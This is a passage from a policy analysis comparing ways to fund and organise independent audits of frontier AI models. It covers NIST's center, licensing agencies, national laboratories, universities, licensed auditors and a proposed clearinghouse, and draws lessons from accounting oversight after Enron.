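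The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord imposes no penalties, names no supervising agency and doesn't specify what auditors must test. Avani Desai, chief executive of a firm that sells AI assurance services, pointed out a loophole in the accord in a Fortune article headed "Who audits the AI auditors?" (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm would benefit from a stricter system, but she raises a good question that the accord doesn't answer.

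Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. An evaluator who stays for weeks can see how people make decisions under pressure and ask for records that a visitor wouldn't know about, as METR did at Anthropic between August and October. But a long stay can also make the evaluator more dependent on the company's goodwill. Nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

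Weeks later, in October, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed that the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was still committed to embedding evaluators. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But if employees believe that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, interviews become much less useful, however much access the contract grants. None of the nine sections in the sponsors' summary of the Frontier Act is about protecting whistleblowers.

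More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking companies for better terms. They want evaluators to have full editorial control over their reports and to disclose their conflicts of interest. They also suggest that each company admit several groups and give them the same access as its own safety staff. Several groups would be harder to silence, because a company that excluded one after a harsh report would have to explain why the others could stay.

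### The clearinghouse plan

A September 2026 plan from the Federation of American Scientists, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, would take the choice of auditor away from the developer. Congress would create an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, through which the government would directly oversee auditing firms. The clearinghouse would accredit firms that met minimum standards and, as a neutral intermediary, assign one to each audit. Developers that joined would pay fees to finance the auditors, including new firms that might otherwise struggle to enter the market.

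Siegel Singh compares the present system to bond ratings before 2008, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has also endorsed paying evaluators from a common pool. Philanthropists have covered some of the cost so far, but Tech Policy Press calls their support unpredictable.

The plan is close to what Duflo and colleagues tested in Gujarat. Like that trial, a clearinghouse would need a second team to repeat some of the auditors' work. Joining would be optional, but Congress could make it mandatory by combining the plan with the Frontier Act, so that the law required an audit and the clearinghouse chose the auditor.

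A clearinghouse could also assemble teams, putting a biosecurity group and a cybersecurity group on the same audit even if they were rivals. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues write that a proper evaluation may need experts in cybersecurity, privacy, mental health, bias and physical safety, and that most small firms can't employ them all. Under the Frontier Act, a verifier could subcontract specialized work but would remain responsible for all of it.

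Whoever licenses or assigns auditors must also decide how thorough an audit should be. Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance as a baseline for frontier AI and moderate assurance for the most advanced developers. The Frontier Act gives verifiers most of the access that a moderate audit needs, but it doesn't set an assurance level. Two verifiers could therefore reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work. Stating the assurance level on each report would let readers see the difference.

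The arrangements differ most in who chooses the auditor and what happens after a bad finding:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who licenses and disciplines | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act, yearly audit | Developer | Developer | No licensing body | Developer publishes a redacted report and sends it to officials |
| Frontier Act, licensed verifier | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer, unless later rules change this | Under secretary, who can revoke the license | Developer must respond; the commerce secretary can restrict the model if danger is imminent |
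| California | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | State agency, with referrals to the attorney general | Report recommends fixes; courts may consider the audit |
| White House accord | Developer | Not specified | Nobody | A committee of the developer's board oversees fixes |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer | Not settled | Nobody | Depends on the contract |
| Clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Pool of developers' fees | Clearinghouse, with government oversight | Not among the plan's four recommendations |

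### Company auditing after Enron

Supporters of private AI auditing often cite the auditing of company accounts as the model. The Transparency Coalition, for example, expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. But in 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen lost its clients and went out of business the next year.

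Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Auditors had largely supervised themselves until then, but the law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that registers audit firms, writes their standards, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's members and approves its rules and budget. A compulsory fee on public companies and brokers pays for most of the board's work.

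Under the law, companies still pay their auditors, but independent directors, rather than the managers whose accounts are checked, now choose the audit firm. Auditors may no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and a new partner must take charge of the audit every five years.

Audit quality probably improved, but the cause is hard to isolate because the law applied to nearly everyone at once. In 2014 John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the law and concluded that financial reporting appeared to have improved, but found only weak evidence that the law was the cause.

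Some governments refused to let the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspect auditors in their countries, even when the auditors' clients sold shares in the United States. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. Those subject to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Clients paid the auditors in both groups, so the results suggest that inspection can improve audits even when the client chooses and pays the auditor.

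Inspection may also drive out bad firms. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors had left the market after the law passed, and that they tended to be worse than those who stayed.

The PCAOB's inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The rate for the four largest firms was lower, at 20% in 2024. The inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, so these figures overstate how common deficiencies are, and a deficient audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong.

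The overseer can also be corrupted. KPMG, one of those four firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from PCAOB staff who had moved to KPMG or hoped to. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. In AI, a similar leak could give a developer an evaluator's private test questions.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could revoke accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. Copying the PCAOB closely would be expensive. Its budget was about $400 million in 2025, roughly 40 times the NIST center's, though it inspects far more firms than AI auditing is likely to have. The PCAOB also lacks firm political protection. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the rules that made its members hard to remove, and in 2025 the House voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the provision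 failed in the Senate on procedural grounds.

Accountants have some advantages that AI auditors lack. They work to detailed standards, and a false account often comes to light when the company runs out of money. A large audit firm also has thousands of clients, so losing one rarely threatens it, while an AI auditor might have only three.

### Would auditors compete on leniency?

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government would require companies to buy oversight from private regulators it had licensed. The government would set the outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and leave the methods to the regulators. Regulators would compete for clients by finding cheaper or more accurate ways to achieve those outcomes. A regulator could lose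 its license if its clients missed the target.

The argument depends on the government being able to measure the outcome even when it doesn't know the best way to achieve it. This is plausible for car accidents, which happen often enough to measure, but much less so for engineered pandemics, where a careless regulator and a careful one could have identical records for decades.

Keller Scholl, an AI policy researcher, calls the approach "catastrophically flawed". *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, by Scholl, argues that AI auditors would behave like the credit rating agencies before 2008. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused the top rating, the bank could go to another. The government had certified the agencies, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival. Scholl also criticizes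 Fathom's version for making verification optional and leaving out the penalties that Hadfield and Clark would let private regulators impose.

A simple calculation shows why rare disasters make this problem worse. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year in profit from a developer that would drop it after a harsh report, and its license is worth $20 million. Leniency is profitable unless the yearly chance of losing the license is more than:

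$2 million ÷ $20 million = 10%.

If the government revokes licenses only after a disaster, and the yearly chance of a disaster is 1%, a lenient auditor's expected penalty is $200,000. If a public body instead repeated a quarter of all audits and caught half of the lenient ones among them, the chance of losing the license would rise to 12.5%, and leniency would no longer be profitable. These figures are invented, and many auditors would be honest anyway, but the calculation helps explain why inspection worked better than reputation in both Gujarat and company auditing.

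The Frontier Act would let the under secretary revoke a verifier's license without waiting for a disaster. But the under secretary may hesitate to do so if there are few licensed verifiers, because developers could be left with nobody to hire. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately kept large accounting firms in business for a similar reason. The bill would require the GAO to report every year on whether the market has enough verifiers and how independent they are.

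How the government pays auditors also matters. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modeled regulatory markets mathematically. They found that paying private regulators only when they caught unsafe behavior could backfire, because companies would adjust their behavior to how hard regulators looked, which would discourage regulators from developing better methods. They recommend paying regulators regularly and withholding the money when they miss a danger they should have detected. Although this evidence is theoretical, it supports paying auditors for accuracy rather than for the number of problems they find.

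A clearinghouse could apply this idea while keeping some of the benefits of competition. It could give more work to auditors whose findings held up when a second team repeated their tests, much as Gujarat paid its most accurate auditors a bonus. Auditors would then compete to satisfy the clearinghouse instead of the developer. To judge their work, the clearinghouse would need expert testers, either its own or from the NIST center or a national laboratory, and those testers would need the same access to the models as the auditors.

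## The options compared on the same test cases

Suppose an American company plans to release a model in three weeks, and its own tests suggest the model could break into a large corporate network without human help. The company has told the government and is willing to give testers a version without safeguards. The law is as it stood in early December 2026. Where a host exists only in a bill, suppose Congress has passed the bill and the host is fully staffed. This assumption makes the proposals look better than they are, but it also makes them easier to compare.

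### Three weeks before release

The NIST center would get the model under its voluntary agreement and test it at taxpayers' expense, with help from the NSA and other agencies. The company and some officials would read the report. The center could not delay the release, although officials above it might. In June, the government was to approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The government finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement de facto licensing and says it is unclear which models the framework covers. The company in this example couldn't look up which test results would lead to a delay.

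An expanded center with $100 million a year and a legal right of access could assign many more people to the tests, and the company couldn't withdraw halfway through. Another office would still have to order any delay.

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Department of Energy could demand the model's weights and training records, and laboratory staff could attack a simulated network on an isolated site. The laboratory would have to cover the cost from its existing budget. The company and Congress would see the results. The department could keep the model off the market if the company refused to cooperate, but not because of poor test results.

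A licensing agency would have the most control. It would use its own testers and be funded by appropriations or fees. It would hold the model back until the agency's head or commissioners approved its release, largely regardless of the date the company had planned.

A university consortium would have to wait for the launch and then test the public version, with its safeguards on, using grants and perhaps the company's free credits. Anyone could read the findings, but the consortium could not have delayed the release.

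Under the July text of the Frontier Act, the company would choose and pay a licensed auditor, which would send its report to the company and a Commerce Department official at the same time. The commerce secretary could suspend the model if the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk. But the auditor would have to report only once every six months, so this release could fall between two reports.

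Three weeks is short for any of these hosts. METR's standard test of an agent takes one or two weeks if little goes wrong. Gottheimer's bill gives the NSA 30 days, with a possible 30 more, so the release could be delayed by up to 39 days beyond the three weeks.

### If the developer refuses access

Without a legal right of access, the NIST center, a laboratory, a university and a contracted evaluator would all have nothing to test before the launch. The penalty for refusing matters more than the choice of host. A licensing agency would have the strongest position, since the company couldn't sell the model without its approval. The Frontier Act would also require access, although a company could look for a licensed auditor that asked for less.

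The president can informally pressure a company. The Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 12 and lifted them on June 30 (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). A similar order would delay the invented model for most of the three weeks. The courts may not stop such pressure. When Anthropic challenged the government's separate decision to label it a supply-chain risk, one court permanently blocked a key designation, but an appeals court upheld another. The NIST center could benefit from such pressure, but only when the president wanted the model tested.

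### If the White House wants the result withheld

Every host in the executive branch does badly here. The administration has already stopped the NIST center's reports once. The president could probably dismiss the head of a licensing agency. Laboratory scientists would keep their jobs, but the Department of Energy could keep their report secret. Officials could justify the secrecy by citing Trump's June order, which classifies the government's process for measuring cyber capabilities.

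The licensed auditor does better because the July Frontier Act would make the company publish a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it, though publication could come more than a week after the launch. The auditor would still depend on a presidential appointee for its license, and a company that also wanted secrecy could redact heavily. A university could publish whatever it found, but it would know much less.

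The company might bypass the White House by sharing the model with Britain's AI Security Institute, but Conner says it is an open question whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### If the developer is the evaluator's main funder

An auditor that the company chose and can replace fails most clearly, for the reasons the Gujarat trial demonstrated. This arrangement may soon be normal, however. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on December 3, companies that had signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. A university team that relied on the company's credits would also be vulnerable, as would a laboratory with a large research contract from the company.

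How much the company pays matters less than whether it can stop paying. If OpenAI and Anthropic split a compulsory levy by revenue, for example, Anthropic would become the evaluator's main funder. Anthropic could lobby for a smaller levy but could not cancel its payment after a harsh report. A fee-funded agency would therefore survive this change better than a private auditor. A clearinghouse would too, if Congress made its fees compulsory.

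### If the harm is discrimination

Suppose instead that employers will use the model to rank job applicants, and it may give some groups lower scores. Most of the arrangements for testing cyberattacks become irrelevant. The June order covers models with advanced cyber capabilities. Reviews under Gottheimer's bill would check whether a model could help with serious cyber threats or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, MeriTalk reports. The Frontier Act's definition of a catastrophe wouldn't normally cover unfair hiring, and a weapons laboratory has no special skill in detecting it. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving the NIST center to the departments of War or State, which would put it even further from this kind of work.

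Universities are the best host for testing a model that ranks job applicants. Researchers could send the model applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the results. They would need about 1,560 applications in each group to distinguish a 50% recommendation rate from a 45% one, at 5% significance and 80% power. The test is affordable, and another team could repeat it. The researchers would also need employers' records to learn how the rankings affect hiring.

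The NIST center could help if its duties included civil rights. Obernolte has argued that the center's evaluations are essential for giving regulators of particular industries the tools they need, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Here, the regulator would be the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which could investigate employers whatever Congress decided about frontier models.

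### If the model's weights are already public

Anyone can now test the cyberattack model, but downloaded copies can't be recalled. A licensing agency therefore loses its main power, because an order against the company wouldn't affect those copies. A private auditor may have no client, especially if the developer is foreign, in which case a public body would have to pay for the work.

The NIST center does well here, as it showed with GLM-5.2. Universities can fine-tune the model and examine its internal workings without permission. The national laboratories' supercomputers also become more useful, since developers no longer have reason to worry about theft. But testers would have to work quickly, because criminals would have the same access. Warning network defenders would be more valuable than sending the developer a long report.

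### The hosts side by side

The table assumes that Congress gives an expanded center a statute, $100 million a year and a right of access, and that a new agency has licensing power. It lists auditors twice because the choice of auditor makes a large difference.

| Host | Independence | Capacity | Funding | Accountability | Authority | Time to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST center today | No developer controls it, but the White House can silence it | Skilled but small; borrows cleared staff | $10 million a year, which Congress can cut | Answers to the president; publishes little about American models | None; companies can refuse access | Already working |
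| Expanded NIST center | Same political weakness, unless the law requires publication | Perhaps 200 people at $500,000 each | Larger, but still needs yearly approval | Congress can check its work against duties in the law | Can demand access; can't delay release | Probably months after the money arrives |
| New licensing agency | President can probably dismiss its leaders | Has to recruit from a small field | Appropriations, or fees that companies can't withhold | Courts and Congress can review its decisions | Strongest, because release needs its approval | Probably years |
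| National laboratory | President can't dismiss its scientists, but its sponsor controls their work | Strong on weapons and secure testing; weak on civil rights | Competes with the sponsor's other projects | Sponsor reviews it; secrecy limits everyone else | Depends on powers Congress gives its sponsor | 90 days in one bill, without new money |
| University consortium | Usually free to publish, but may rely on company gifts | Good on public products; few cleared staff | Mostly short grants | Outsiders can repeat its open work | None | Now for public models; longer for a secure facility |
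| Licensed auditor the developer chooses | Client can replace it after a harsh report | Can pay high salaries, but firms are small | Client's fees | Government can revoke its license | Legal access; an official can act on its report | About 18 months under the July Frontier Act |
| Auditor a clearinghouse assigns | Developer can't choose it; politicians may influence the clearinghouse | Can combine specialists from several firms | Pooled fees, secure only if compulsory | A second team can check its work | Depends on the law that creates it | Unknown; needs rules and accredited firms |

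Some of these choices hardly depend on how someone weights the measures. The expanded center is at least as good as the present one on every measure except start-up time. An assigned auditor also has clear advantages over one the developer chooses, unless setting up the clearinghouse would take too long.

Other choices depend heavily on how much weight each criterion gets. Someone who cares most about stopping a dangerous release should prefer a licensing agency, but only if they can wait for it and accept the risk of political misuse. For a model due in three weeks, the existing NIST center is the obvious choice, with a laboratory's help if the tests involve nuclear secrets. Someone more worried about developers' influence than the president's can choose any publicly funded host. If the president's influence is the greater worry, auditors and universities look better, provided they have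 a legal right to publish.

Independence and capacity are harder to trade off because each is worth less without the other. Suppose an expanded center would have an 80% chance of finding the model's worst ability, while a university team would have only a 30% chance. If the university published 95% of such findings, the public would learn of the danger 28.5% of the time. The center would do better for the public only if officials let it publish more than:

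28.5% ÷ 80% ≈ 36% of its findings.

These figures are invented, but they show that if officials suppressed most of the center's reports, someone who wants the public informed could reasonably choose the weaker tester. Someone who mainly wants officials to know about the danger would still choose the center.

### What other industries do

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) approached the choice in *Public vs Private Bodies* by studying who audits nine other kinds of risk. Eight are American: aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, securities ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defense contractors. The ninth is large online platforms in the European Union.

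For each case, Stein and colleagues recorded whether public bodies or private firms developed the audit, collected the evidence and judged it. They then rated the industry as low, medium or high on factors such as the harm it could cause to outsiders. Public bodies tended to do more when a few companies dominated an industry and its "criticality" was high, meaning it involved serious or uncertain risks, sensitive information and claims that are expensive to check. For example, aviation officials take part in all three stages, while private firms do most of the auditing of radio devices.

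From these patterns they derived three steps for choosing an auditor:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. A critical one needs a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently, or could acquire them. If there are many audits and little sensitive information, private firms may do better.
3. Choose the kind of auditor that fits both answers.

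For AI, they recommend that public bodies participate directly in critical tests that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight could check companies' governance and security and run standard benchmarks from outside.

This advice works well for the hypothetical cyberattack model. The danger to outsiders is serious, the findings could help criminals, and a standard benchmark might miss the most dangerous abilities, so the government would run the attack tests while a private firm checked whether the company had followed its safety plan. The advice also makes sense for the hiring model, where outside researchers could do much of the testing because it needs no secret information.

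It works badly when the White House wants the result withheld. Stein and colleagues, writing two years before *Trump v. Slaughter*, treat public bodies as highly independent because the public scrutinizes them, but that scrutiny is hard when the findings are secret. Their alternative, an auditor appointed by a public body, is safer only if that body can't stop the auditor from publishing.

The study has other limits, most of which Stein and colleagues acknowledge. It describes who does the auditing but doesn't measure whether the auditing works. It counts aviation as a case of heavy public involvement, yet the FAA failed to understand the Boeing 737 MAX's new flight-control system. The range of possible ratings for advanced AI is also too wide to settle the central question. On a scale from 1 to 3, securities ratings averaged 1.5 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, while advanced AI could be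 anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. Someone who thinks AI is about as risky as securities ratings and someone who compares it to a nuclear plant could both follow the three steps and reach opposite conclusions.

Their estimate that a public body would need hundreds of auditors is also rough. They took the number of staff doing similar work at other agencies, divided it by the industry's revenue and multiplied it by the $25 billion they used for American AI. For aviation, this gives:

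1,822 staff ÷ $63 billion × $25 billion ≈ 723 staff.

The same method gives about 160 staff if the comparison is with medical devices and 1,670 if it is with nuclear cybersecurity. The aviation figure would rise to about 2,500 if the calculation used the $87 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning by mid-2026. But a company's models don't necessarily become three times as hard to test when its earnings triple.

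Their estimate for individual tests is more useful here. If AI proved highly critical, they expected expert attacks on a single model to take 10 to 100 people working for a month. Finishing in three weeks would take roughly 14 to 140 people. At $500,000 per person, the NIST center's present budget would pay for 20 people, so even the low estimate would occupy most of them.

### Combining the hosts

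Congress could have one public body set the methods and hold the secret material while other hosts do much of the testing. The Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill sponsored by Cantwell, Young and two others, would move partway toward this. It would have NIST, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation coordinate testbeds that use the national laboratories, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. Kratsios wants the NIST center to concentrate on standards, and that focus would suit it to set the methods.

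In the hypothetical case, the center would receive the model and decide which dangers to test for. A national laboratory would run the version without safeguards on an isolated network. An auditor from a clearinghouse would interview the company's staff and read its internal test results. University researchers would already have tested the methods on open-weight models, an approach Stein and colleagues recommend as a way around limits on access. A compulsory levy would pay for the work, and the commerce secretary would decide whether to delay the release.

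*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three newer proposals that combine the roles differently. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used even internally. In the invented case, the evaluators would probably know about the model long before the three weeks began. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before release but leave the testing to independent verification organizations. Trahan's revised Frontier Act would also use these organizations, but without binding federal safety standards.

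Under the SAFE draft, the commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months. Until then, the secretary could stop the invented model but would not have the embedded evaluators who are supposed to show whether stopping it is necessary. The NIST center could do that evaluation in the meantime if it had enough staff.

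### What could go wrong with a combination

Several teams could waste time doing the same work. If three teams each took a week, one after another, to connect the model to their tools, setup would use up all three weeks before anyone finished testing. If they worked at the same time, the company would have to support all of them at once. Sharing the setup would help. Some repetition is worthwhile, as it was in Gujarat, but the public body should choose which tests to repeat.

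Splitting the work can also leave nobody responsible for the whole result. The NIST center's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined two flaws that had at first seemed useless. If a laboratory had found one flaw and a private auditor had found the other, each might have called its own flaw harmless. One team needs to see all the findings and sign the final conclusion.

Testers who share a method can all make the same mistake. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. If the public body chose an outdated cyberattack test, a laboratory and three auditors could all run it correctly and miss the same danger. Each team should therefore have some time and money for tests of its own.

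The most serious weakness is that if one public body controls the methods, the secrets and the auditors' licenses, a president can influence every tester at once by replacing its head. All three newer bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, where the White House has already interfered with the NIST center. Congress could reduce this risk by letting each tester send its conclusions directly to congressional committees and publish an unclassified summary by a fixed date. Auditors might still hold back if the same official could revoke their licenses, so a court or another agency should hear their appeals.

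State governments could provide another check. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so California could continue to give auditors its own credential under any of them. But neither California's credential nor New York's AI office would give testers access to the classified information they might need to judge the most dangerous models.
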